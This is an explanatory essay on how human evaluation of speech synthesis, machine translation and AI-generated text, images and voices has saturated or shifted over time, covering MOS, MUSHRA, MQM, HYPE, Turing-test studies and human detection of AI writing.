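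A fall of this size can hide most of the progress in a field. Suppose a voice scored 3.5 in 2013 and a new voice scores 4.0 today. The gain between the published scores is half a point, but if today's listeners give the old voice 2.5 when they hear it beside the new one, the gain is 1.5 points. Researchers can correct for such a shift by linking the two tests through the old voices, but they cannot recover the lost difference between the two old systems, because the new listeners' ratings no longer separate them.

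The same researchers later ran four experiments based on the 2013 contest. *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary by ADAPT, the Irish research centre where two of them work, reports that a system's score again depended on whether the other systems were better or worse. The researchers recommended using more robust tests such as MUSHRA until something better exists.

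### Do anchors hold the scale in place?

If scores depend on the other clips in a test, an evaluator could include some of the same clips, called anchors, in every test. Blizzard introduced benchmark systems as anchors in 2008 to make results easier to compare from year to year. Natural speech can serve as an anchor at the top of the scale.

MUSHRA (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor) builds anchors into the protocol. Listeners compare several versions of the same sentence on one screen and score each from 0 to 100. They can also play a labelled recording of the real speaker, called the reference. The clips they score include an unlabelled copy of that recording, the hidden reference, and at least one deliberately poor version, the low anchor. When engineers test audio compression, the low anchor is typically a muffled copy of the original.

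The 2023 Blizzard Challenge tested French voices in two stages (Perrotin, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023, *Le Challenge Blizzard 2023*). The organisers first ran a MOS test on all the entries, then put the three or four with the best scores into a MUSHRA test with a hidden reference and a baseline system. Listeners had to play every clip at least twice, sort the clips by score, and listen again from worst to best before moving on.

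Scores remain relative even when a test includes anchors. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an earlier experiment that kept the MUSHRA anchors constant but changed the mix of other clips. The scores still depended on whether most of those clips were good or bad. Anchors fix one or two points on the scale, but listeners can still spread out or compress their ratings along the rest of it.

Old anchors also become less useful as systems improve. By 2013 most Blizzard entries were much better than the benchmarks, so the benchmarks no longer helped listeners tell the leading systems apart. *The DeepZen Speech Synthesis System for Blizzard Challenge 2023* (2023), a paper from one of the competing teams, reports that the two baselines scored so low in that year's MOS test that they somewhat compressed the scores of the best entries, and gives this as the reason for the extra MUSHRA test. Keeping a weak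 anchor for comparison with earlier years may therefore hide some of the differences between the best current systems.

The Blizzard organisers chose to make differences between entries as visible as possible. Before the MOS test, listeners heard the same sentence from ten systems, to encourage them to use the full scale. The French instructions for MUSHRA also told listeners to use the whole scale, though the English ones did not. Using the full scale this way makes scores hard to compare between years, but it suits a contest whose main purpose is to rank that year's entries.

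### When synthesis scores as high as the recording

In the 2021 Blizzard Challenge, listeners' naturalness scores for Microsoft's entry did not differ significantly from those for the real speaker, as *DelightfulTTS* (2021) reports. That doesn't mean that they were equally natural, only that the test could not separate them. The results from 2023 show how much this can depend on the protocol. *MuLanTTS* (2023), the paper on Microsoft's entry that year, gives its scores in the main task under both methods:

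| Test | Microsoft's voice | Recording of the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| MOS, 1 to 5 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| MUSHRA, 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

MUSHRA scores appear here on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100. Perrotin and colleagues reached the same conclusion for the contest as a whole: some systems were indistinguishable from natural speech in the MOS test, but none were in the MUSHRA test. Listeners hear small faults more easily when they can directly compare versions of the same sentence.

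Some of the gap may also come from the exclusion rule. The organisers excluded anyone who gave the hidden reference recording an average below 80, which removed 16 of the 63 people who completed the MUSHRA test in the main task. This catches careless listeners, but it also guarantees the recording a high score, because it would exclude a careful listener who found the recording dull and gave it an average of 75. As synthetic voices improve, it becomes less safe to assume that anyone who doesn't rate the recording highly wasn't paying attention.

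A reference also favours one way of reading a sentence, though speakers can read it correctly in many ways. Cooper raises this problem for automatic scores that compare synthetic speech with a recording. In MUSHRA, listeners might also mark down a good reading because it differs from the reference.

Similarity ratings caused even more trouble. For a second task, teams had to imitate a speaker from two hours of recordings, and listeners, most of whom didn't know her, rated how much each voice resembled hers. Five synthetic voices scored higher on average than her own recordings. The organisers had chosen reference clips that covered the full range of her voice, and they concluded that strangers could not learn that range from four samples. Eight of her friends and relatives did much better. They identified her real voice as "exactly the same person" more than 70% of the time, and only Microsoft's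 entry matched it.

Listeners' native language affected the results more than their expertise did. Native French speakers gave lower scores than non-native listeners and noticed many more differences between systems, even when asked about sound quality rather than words. Speech experts and other listeners found similar differences. The number of listeners also matters. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an analysis of the 2013 Blizzard data in which the set of significant differences stabilized only at about 30 listeners.

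Tests of intelligibility reached a ceiling as well. Blizzard listeners type out sentences that are grammatical but meaningless, so they can't guess a word from its context. In 2023 the best systems had a median error rate of zero. The organisers had added a harder test with French words with two pronunciations, such as *fils* ("son" or "threads"). Only systems that used a language model made few mistakes. This test could still separate the entries because it examined one specific difficulty rather than general intelligibility.

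### What speech researchers use in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Cooper thought there was abundant evidence that MOS tests had become saturated. She also cited evidence that direct comparisons and MUSHRA-style tests are better at telling systems apart. In an A/B test, the listener chooses the better of two clips. In a comparison MOS (CMOS) test, the listener also rates how much better it is. *TTSDS2* (2025) describes the usual CMOS scale, which runs from −3 (clip A is much worse than clip B) to +3 (much better), and recommends CMOS for fine distinctions when ordinary MOS scores may saturate. But its listening tests still included ordinary MOS ratings.

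MOS remains in use partly because comparing systems in pairs costs more. Twenty systems need 20 sets of ratings, but they form 190 pairs. Cooper describes a way to reduce the work by using an algorithm to choose, during the test, which pairs need more votes. Evaluators who keep using MOS can counter its saturation by selecting clips on which the systems sound most different, but this may exaggerate how often ordinary users would notice the differences.

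On the TTS Arena website, volunteers hear two synthetic voices and choose one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking, much as chat model leaderboards do. *TTSDS* used the arena's results to represent the newest generation of systems, and included only those released in 2023 and 2024. Such a ranking doesn't depend on what listeners mean by a 4, but it can't be compared with the older Blizzard scores unless someone enters the old voices in the arena too.

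CSTR's *Submissions and listening test results from previous Blizzard Challenges*, an archive at the University of Edinburgh, has the material for that kind of comparison. It offers the audio and ratings from many of the contests, including the extended 2013 set, and researchers can play those clips to new listeners beside clips from current systems. Cooper warns against pooling the scores from separate MOS tests instead, because each test has its own biases.

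Many researchers now doubt that a single score for isolated sentences is worth keeping. Google's *Assessing the Quality of Long-Form Synthesized Speech* (2019) found that listeners rated sentences differently depending on whether they heard the surrounding text. In *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation* (2025), 22 researchers, including Bailly and André, argue that a recording is a poor gold standard for human speech because it can't adjust to a listener's reactions or to background noise, as people do when they speak.

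They recommend choosing a test to fit the use, and propose no general replacement for MOS or MUSHRA. Listeners to a synthetic audiobook might press a key whenever a pause or an intonation sounds wrong, which shows the developer where the faults are. For a voice assistant, the evaluator might measure how soon it starts to speak and whether its timing suits the conversation. For station announcements, the evaluator could test whether people understand more of the message when the voice adapts to the noise.

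## Machine translation, 2018–2021: when outputs neared human quality

In 2018, the year after WMT adopted direct assessment, researchers at Microsoft used a version of it to test a new system for translating Chinese news into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., 2018) reported that raters scored the system's output as highly as a professional translation. The team published the translations and all the ratings, which allowed several other researchers to judge the same texts again under different rules. Most of their tests favoured the human translation.

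### The parity claim

Hassan and colleagues defined a system as reaching human parity if raters' scores for its translations do not differ significantly from their scores for human translations of the same sentences. Such a system may still make mistakes, and the team did not extend its claim of parity to other languages or subjects.

The texts came from the 2017 WMT test set. Bilingual crowd workers scored one translation at a time, using the slider to rate how accurately the English conveyed the Chinese sentence. They saw the source instead of a reference, so a faulty reference could not affect their scores. The researchers compared nine sets of translations, three of them human: a new one that Microsoft commissioned, WMT's reference, and Google Translate output that people had corrected. They standardised each worker's scores and applied a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks two systems'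 scores together and checks whether one system's scores tend to be higher.

| Translation | Average score | Average z |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 | 0.237 |
| New human translation | 68.5 | 0.220 |
| Google Translate, corrected by people | 67.3 | 0.141 |
| Best system of WMT 2017 | 62.3 | −0.094 |
| WMT's human reference | 62.1 | −0.115 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 | −0.468 |

Microsoft's best system tied with the new human translation and significantly outscored the other two human versions. This result combines three runs on the same sentences. Hassan and colleagues also ran the test on three other samples. The new human translation outscored all of Microsoft's new systems in five of the six runs, but never by a significant margin.

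### Chinese that began as English

WMT had built its test set for use in both directions, so half of the Chinese sentences were translations of English news, which Microsoft's system was translating back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more conventional than original writing, a quality linguists call translationese. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found signs of it in the test set, where the original Chinese had about 13% more distinct words than the same amount of translated Chinese.

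Five people then ranked three translations of 503 sentences: the new human translation, Microsoft's and Google's. For sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation was significantly better than Microsoft's. For those originally written in English, Microsoft's was slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

Microsoft's own ratings show the same split. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) separated them by whether the source text was originally written in Chinese or had been translated into it. On original Chinese, the human translation averaged 67.1 and Microsoft's best system 64.3. On translated Chinese, the human translation averaged 70.0 and the system 73.8. Averaging these opposite results produced the overall tie.

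Both halves were also small. Microsoft reported at least 1,827 scores per system, but the workers had rated only 181 distinct sentences, about nine times each. Repeated ratings make a sentence's score more precise but provide little evidence of how well the system would translate other sentences.

### One sentence or the whole article

Using texts originally written in Chinese did not always restore raters' preference for the human translation. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, used only articles that journalists had written in Chinese, and hired professional translators as raters. The raters saw the human and machine translations together, without labels, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Four raters also saw the Chinese and judged adequacy, while four others saw only the English and judged fluency.

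| Criterion | Text shown | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | One sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy | Whole article | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency | One sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency | Whole article | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

The researchers used a sign test, which excludes ties, to check whether the remaining verdicts could plausibly be due to chance. The preference for the human translation was significant in every row except the first, where the machine had a small lead that was not significant.

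Some errors are visible only across sentences. In a six-sentence article about an app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while Microsoft's system used three different names, one of them "Twitter Move Car". A rater who sees only one sentence can't notice the inconsistency. The system translated each sentence separately, so it could keep names consistent only by luck.

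Judging whole articles reduces a test's statistical power, because each article yields one verdict instead of several. Graham and colleagues calculated that a test on 55 documents would have less than a 20% chance of detecting a gap like the one between the human translation and its closest rival in Microsoft's data. A tie in such a test is therefore poor evidence of parity. The whole-article result was a significant preference, so the low power doesn't undermine it.

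They proposed a compromise in which raters score single sentences but read them in order within the article. They tried it with crowd workers and direct assessment on about 900 sentences originally written in Chinese. The human translation averaged 80.3 and Microsoft's system 76.5, a significant difference. The workers also scored whole articles, giving the human translation 78.9 and the system 76.0, but with only about 110 articles per translation, that difference was not significant.

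### Professional translators and other bilinguals

Toral and colleagues used five raters: two professional translators and three language technology researchers who were native Chinese speakers. For text originally written in Chinese, the professionals significantly preferred the human translation to Microsoft's machine translation. The researchers also preferred it, but not significantly. Agreement was low within both groups (kappa was 0.254 between the professionals and 0.130 among the researchers), and both groups were too small to be representative.

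The table compares the main tests of adequacy or overall quality, all with the same human translation and the same Microsoft system.

| Chinese source | Context | Raters | Human translation significantly better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half translated from English | One sentence | Crowd workers | No |
| Original | One sentence | Professionals | No |
| Original | Neighbouring source sentences | Researchers | No |
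| Original | Neighbouring source sentences | Professionals | Yes |
| Original | Whole article | Professionals | Yes |
| Original | Sentences in article order | Crowd workers | Yes |

The evidence is strongest for using original source text and for giving raters context. In each case, researchers changed that one choice and kept the same type of rater, and the raters again preferred the human translation. The evidence that the type of rater matters is weaker, because crowd workers also detected the difference between human and machine translation once the test used original Chinese text, context and a large enough sample.

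The result also depends on which human translation the system is compared with. Toral and colleagues found grammatical errors and omissions in the human translation Microsoft had commissioned, and suspected that it was the work of an inexperienced translator or corrected machine output. For *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), Läubli, Castilho and colleagues bought a second translation from another agency, which edited it heavily for natural English. Professionals reading whole articles preferred this translation to Microsoft's machine output for fluency by 61% to 18%. Its 50% to 41% lead on adequacy was not significant, apparently because the editing had removed some content.

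A bilingual researcher on the team then marked errors in 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them. Microsoft's output had at least one error in 118 sentences, the second human translation in 103 and the first in 81. The researcher found incorrect words in 57% of the machine's sentences (85 of 150), while Microsoft, in its own check of 500 sentences, had found them in under 8%. The samples differed, but a gap that large suggests the two teams counted errors very differently.

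In another language pair, English to Czech, a system at WMT 2018 significantly outscored the human reference. For 2019 the organisers switched to texts originally written in English and let raters see the surrounding document. The same system then scored significantly below the human translation, although the test texts were also new.

### Scoring by marking errors

In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework, raters mark each error in a translation, and a formula turns the marks into a score. The marks show what the rater objected to, which a slider score doesn't. MQM came from research projects that the European Union funded between 2012 and 2018. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted it for comparing strong translation systems.

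A professional translator reads the source and the translation in document order, one segment at a time (usually a sentence). The rater highlights each error span, up to five per segment, and gives it a category and a severity. The main categories are:

- accuracy, which includes mistranslations, omissions, additions and untranslated text
- fluency, which includes grammar, spelling and punctuation
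- terminology
- style
- local conventions, such as the format of names and dates

A major error may confuse or mislead the reader. A minor error is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning, and a neutral mark records only the rater's preference.

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Major | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor punctuation | 0.1 |
| Neutral | 0 |
| Segment too garbled to mark single errors | 25 |

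Lower scores are better. The MQM standard recommends 10 points for a major error, but Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and found that 5 best balanced a stable ranking with clear differences among systems. They therefore chose the weight on statistical grounds, and it does not mean that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one.

Suppose the source means "The company, which closed its Leipzig plant last year, will hire 200 workers." The system produces "The company, which opened its Leipzig plant last year will hire 200 worker." One rater might mark it like this:

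| Error span | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| opened | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| missing comma after "year" | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| worker | Fluency: grammar | Minor | 1 |
| Total | | | 6.1 |

If a second rater overlooks the comma and a third overlooks "worker", their totals are 6.0 and 5.1. The segment's score is the average of the three raters' totals, about 5.7. Most of that score comes from "opened", which a reader without the source would probably not question.

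### The 2020 contest, rated again

Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to entries from WMT 2020. They took ten sets of translations, including human ones, for each of two directions, English to German and Chinese to English. Six professionals per direction marked the translations, with three raters for every segment. For comparison, crowd workers and a separate group of professionals also scored the translations from 0 to 6. The table shows how the human translations and some of the leading systems ranked. WMT had not rated one of the human translations from Chinese, so its ranking for that direction has only nine places.

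| Translation | WMT | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM | MQM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *English to German* | | | | | |
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human P (paraphrase) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2.25 |
| *Chinese to English* | | | | | |
| Human A | – | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.43 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3.62 |
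| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5.03 |
| DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5.48 |

Under MQM, every human translation ranked above every system. In WMT's own evaluation, one human translation had ranked last in each language direction. For Chinese to English, the WMT and MQM rankings were negatively correlated.

WMT's Chinese-to-English raters were crowd workers who compared each output with a reference, so the two protocols differed in more than error marking. Comparing the two groups that used the 0–6 scale is cleaner, although the professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowd only one. The professionals' scores on this scale produced nearly the same ranking as MQM, which suggests that the choice of raters affected the ranking more than error marking did. MQM adds finer distinctions and shows where a system fails. In English to German, for instance, the systems lost about four times as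 many points for mistranslations as the human translators did.

### Why a protocol can stop working

Toral and colleagues concluded that human evaluation has to become more discriminating as the gap between machines and translators narrows. A rater's bias may not change which system wins when systems differ widely, but the same bias can change the result when they are close. Suppose raters give literal translations three extra points out of 100. A literal translation that deserves 15 points less than a free one still loses by 12, but one that deserves only two points less wins by one.

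There is some evidence for this bias. Linguists produced the paraphrased German version by rewording an existing human translation as freely as they could. WMT's raters, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked it last, while the professionals ranked it above every system. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers favour literal translations because these are easier to check.

Using source text that was itself a translation had a similar effect. Graham and colleagues found that it raised nearly all systems' scores at WMT in 2017 and 2018, by an average of 1.7 to 18 points depending on the translation direction. The systems' ranking usually changed little, because they all benefited. Human translations benefit less. In Microsoft's data, the best system scored 9.5 points higher on translated Chinese than on original Chinese, while the human translation scored only 2.9 points higher.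 Translated source text could therefore change the result of a comparison between a machine and a person, even though it hardly affected how machines ranked against each other.

Raters also need to notice the errors that remain. In English to German, the crowd's average scores for the ten translations ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31 on the 0–6 scale, which looked like a ceiling effect. Professionals still saw large differences using the same texts and scale, and their average scores ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

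### Objections to the stricter protocols

The stricter protocols cost more. The MQM guidelines estimate about a dollar per segment for three raters, so marking ten translations of 2,000 segments would cost around $20,000. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a ranking close to that of their full data requires 951 segment ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) notes that a fair test of a new model requires raters to judge the older ones again, so the expense recurs. Error Span Annotation, a later and cheaper protocol, drops the error categories.

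Professionals also disagree about which words are wrong. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, measured the overlap between two raters' error spans with a character-level F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. If one rater marks 10 characters as errors, another marks 20, and they share 5, the score is 2 × 5 / (10 + 20), or 0.33, assuming they agree on severity. Scores between professionals ranged from 0.31 to 0.35.

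Missed errors account for some of this. When raters reviewed their own marks, they added 30% more error marks for Chinese to English and 41% more for English to German. Agreement rose after the review but stayed below 0.4. Taste probably also contributes, since Zouhar and colleagues describe the marked errors in a typical example from WMT 2026 as mostly subjective preferences.

Much of this disagreement can average out when systems are ranked over many segments. Differences in strictness are a larger risk. In the Chinese-to-English data, the strictest of Freitag and colleagues' raters gave an average of 6.27 error points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50. That gap is larger than the one between the human translations and the best system. The researchers had each rater mark all ten translations of the same documents, so a strict rater raised the error scores of all ten.

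Critics of the parity claim may also have searched for a protocol that favours human translators. Läubli and colleagues stated in 2018 that they assumed human translation was still better and wanted to know which protocol would show this. If evaluators accept a protocol because it ranks human translation higher, its results are not evidence that human translation is better.

However, the main changes had reasons that did not depend on whether humans or machines would win. Users rarely need a system to translate text back into the language it came from, and people normally read news as whole articles. The new protocols also didn't favour human translators on every point. The second agency's translation had no significant lead in adequacy, and human translators received more MQM penalty points than machines for adding content that was not in the source. The human lead in English to German doesn't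 depend on the choice of weights, because all three human translations scored better than every system on major errors alone and on minor errors alone.

The effect of using professional translators as raters is harder to isolate. Translators may share standards with the colleagues whose work they judge, and readers may not care about every difference translators notice. None of these studies measured whether readers understood the news better when a human had translated it.

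## Asking people whether a human made it, 2019–2026

Researchers in the dispute over translation parity compared quality scores for human and machine output, but evaluators can also ask people directly whether a person or a machine made something. If half the outputs are human and raters are right only half the time, they are doing no better than guessing. This standard looks stable because 50% means the same thing every year, whereas the meaning of a 4 out of 5 can shift. By 2026 many groups of raters were at or near 50%, while others looking at similar outputs were right almost every time.

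### HYPE and generated faces

*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a standard protocol for running this test on images. Workers on Mechanical Turk see one image at a time and call it real or fake. Half the images come from the generator and half from the photographs it was trained on, and the workers know this. To qualify, they must first correctly label at least 65% of real images and 65% of generated ones.

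The timed version measures the shortest viewing time people need to tell real images from generated ones. The first image appears for 500 milliseconds, followed by visual noise that removes the afterimage. A correct answer shortens the next exposure and a mistake lengthens it, between limits of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. These adjustments are meant to settle at the exposure time where the worker is right about 75% of the time. Each worker completes three rounds of 150 images, and the score is the average of the most frequent exposure time in each round. Better generators score higher because people need longer to spot their images.

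In the untimed version, workers judge 50 real and 50 generated images at their own pace, and the score is the share they get wrong. A score of 50% means workers do no better than chance, and a higher score means the generated images look more real than the photographs. With 30 workers, this version costs about $60 per generator, compared with $360 for the timed version.

| Generator | Image size in pixels | Timed score | Error rate |
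|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 64 × 64 | 439 ms | 50.7% |
| ProGAN | 64 × 64 | 364 ms | 40.3% |
| BEGAN | 64 × 64 | about 100 ms | 10.0% |
| WGAN-GP | 64 × 64 | about 100 ms | 3.8% |
| StyleGAN | 1,024 × 1,024 | 363 ms | 27.6% |
| StyleGAN, more varied output | 1,024 × 1,024 | 241 ms | 19.0% |

These scores are for faces. StyleGAN reached the guessing level only on tiny images, which have little detail to get wrong. The last two rows differ in a setting that trades variety for realism. Making that trade raises HYPE scores because raters never judge variety, and Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring variety separately.

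The two scores for StyleGAN's small faces are hard to reconcile. Workers with unlimited time misjudged half the images, so no length of exposure should have let them judge 75% correctly, and the timed score should have risen towards one second. Practice may explain why it didn't, because workers in the timed version saw 450 images and learned after each one whether they had been right.

### Untrained readers and GPT-3

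Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, ran a similar test on text. Each of 780 Mechanical Turk workers read five short stories, news articles or recipes. People wrote some of them, and either GPT-2 or its larger successor, GPT-3, generated the rest. Workers identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, yet they answered "definitely" about as often with both.

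When the model was GPT-3, workers judged nearly two thirds of the texts to be human, and they hardly agreed with one another. Many underestimated the model. One thought a machine wouldn't understand a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son, but GPT-3 had written that story. In a sample of 150 explanations, nearly half the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or tone, and only a quarter concerned content. Workers cited spelling and grammar mistakes as evidence of both human and machine authorship.

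The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training on new groups of workers. One group read instructions on what to look for, such as repetition and factual errors, and what to ignore, such as grammar. Another practised on three texts and saw the answer and an explanation after each one. A third practised on three pairs, each with one human and one machine text.

| Training | Stories | News | Recipes | Overall |
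|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 50% | 56% | 50% | 52% |
| Examples | 57% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Pairs | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% |

Only the training with examples significantly improved accuracy overall, and the gain was not significant for any single kind of text. The training had a larger effect on what workers looked at, doubling the share of their reasons that concerned content to 50%. Clark and colleagues advise evaluators who use such quick tests to train raters with examples, ask them to explain their answers, and publish the instructions.

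### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a harder version, in which a judge can question both candidates. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran it with 284 people in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. A judge chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Two of the language models were also tested with a persona prompt, which told them to act as an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and usually replies in under five words.

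| Machine | Chosen as human, all judges | Undergraduates | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 17% | 25% |

ELIZA's low score shows that these judges could recognise a weak machine, which matters because a machine could win half its games if the judges weren't trying. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than half its games, which guessing can't explain. But the same model won only 36% without the persona, so the result applies to the model and prompt together. Every machine did worse against the undergraduates, by 6 to 21 points, possibly because the undergraduates could ask about campus life.

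Results for the same model can differ even more between studies. GPT-4o won 21% of its games here, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people took it for a human 77% of the time after five minutes of conversation.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail in Finnish, which is scarce in training data and has a colloquial form far from the written one. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own role prompt, and the software matched the length of its answers to those of the human player. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to tell the model from the person. When judges relied on language, most often treating colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, the share of wrong verdicts exceeded the share of right ones by 35 percentage points.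 When they probed for known weaknesses of language models, right verdicts led by 29 points, though in only 24 exchanges.

### Readers who know the style

The strongest evidence against treating a score near 50% as final comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). Nine freelancers read English nonfiction articles. Half came from established publications, and a language model wrote the other half to the same headlines. Four freelancers never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. They labelled 57% of the machine articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones. The other five often worked with AI writing. Without training or feedback, they caught 93% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles.

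They had learned what the current models sounded like. The inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word, while the experienced ones knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also knew that a grammatical slip points to a person. But what they had learned did not always carry over to new models, as the results for two of them show:

| Source of the machine articles | Caught by majority vote | Caught by reader 2 | Caught by reader 3 |
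|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 90% | 17% |
| o1-pro, told which signs to avoid | 100% | 87% | 0% |

OpenAI released o1-pro while the study was running. Reader 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro's articles contained both. Reader 2 relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude. In the batch with Claude's articles, this reader mistook 20% of the AI articles for human writing and 30% of the human articles for AI writing. The majority vote stayed accurate because the five readers looked for different things.

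The study shows that such readers exist but not how common they are, because the researchers recruited four more readers with similar backgrounds after one did very well. Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for people who often used chatbots, but their judges saw only short chat messages, and the persona hid the models' usual style. Chatting with a model may also teach people less about its prose than editing that prose does.

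### Differences that raters miss

Raters can fail for two reasons: the outputs may no longer differ, or they may differ in ways the raters don't notice. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated the two. They paired human and GPT answers to questions about short stories, using only correct answers. Each of 3,824 people saw one pair and had to pick out either the AI answer or the human one. The researchers measured sensitivity, written d′:

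d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is how often judges say "the first answer" when that is right, and F is how often they say it when it is wrong. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. If H is 75% and F is 25%, d′ is about 1.35. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and a negative value means judges systematically choose the wrong answer.

| Judge and task | GPT-4 answers | GPT-5 answers |
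|---|---|---|
| People, find the AI answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People, find the human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Same GPT model, find the AI answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| Same GPT model, find the human answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |

People were much worse at telling human answers from GPT-5's than from GPT-4's, although the text still contained most of the evidence. A simple statistical model that used 12 features, such as length, typos and punctuation, was 98.3% accurate with GPT-4 and 92.5% accurate with GPT-5. GPT-4's answers had been longer than people's, but GPT-5's were not, and the useful signs of AI were now heavier punctuation and fewer typos. Many judges still treated length as a sign of AI. Frequent chatbot users no longer did, and they performed better, though only when they had to find the AI answer.

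Other models can also detect differences that most people miss. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked 72 language models whether a person or an AI had written each document. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. GPT-4o, from 2024, reached only 55% accuracy on a smaller sample. The newer models did nearly as well on stories from after their training, so they probably had not just memorized the test documents.

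The signs of AI writing keep changing. *StoryScope* (2026) calls AI style "increasingly fleeting" and notes that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em dashes. It also cites an experiment in which training a model to imitate human style cut automatic detection of its creative writing from 97% to 3%. Narrative choices were a steadier guide. In a set of 61,608 stories, a classifier that used only those choices kept over 97% of the performance of one that also used style.

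### Results for text, images and speech in 2026

Most readers still do poorly on text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews studies in which spine surgeons, psychologists and university instructors could not reliably tell AI writing from human writing. In one study, 63 lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Practice within a test helps only briefly. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of news texts, accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items, but after about 30 it fell as readers tired and increasingly answered "fake".

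People's accuracy on images depends heavily on which pictures are chosen. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) picked 120 difficult images, some real and some from Midjourney, and 165 people averaged 54% accuracy. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested 1,664 people on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, and they averaged 85.2%. People who reported more exposure to AI were somewhat more accurate.

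Kim and Kim found an error rate of about 15%, compared with 27.6% for StyleGAN in 2019. Both studies took their real photographs from the FFHQ collection. The error rate may have fallen because people have learned what generated portraits look like, or because the newer generators have a recognisable style, rather than because image generators became less realistic in six years. Many participants in the later study mentioned a painting-like look. The studies also used different raters, devices and ways of choosing images. Kim and Kim call their result a "time-stamped snapshot" and say that they did not aim to set a permanent benchmark.

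Including the 2019 faces in both years' tests would show whether people now spot them more easily. Researchers still could not determine how realistic the new faces would have looked to people in 2019, because raters have learned since then.

How well listeners can tell real speech from fake depends on the task. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) summarises one study in which 529 listeners sorted real and fake recordings correctly 73% of the time, and another from 2025 in which listeners identified AI recordings only about 60% of the time. Conversation is harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged each spoken-dialogue system to be human at most 38% of the time, compared with 87% for real speakers in English and 70% in Chinese. Asking listeners whether a speaker is human can therefore still measure how far spoken-dialogue systems have to go.

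### What the criterion leaves out

If raters do clearly better than chance, the outputs differ from human work in some way those raters can notice. A score near 50% shows only that those raters, with that much time and practice, didn't find a difference. That is still useful to know when the concern is deception, such as when a bank wants to know how many of its customers a cloned voice would fool. The bank should test people like its customers and repeat the test when voice generators change.

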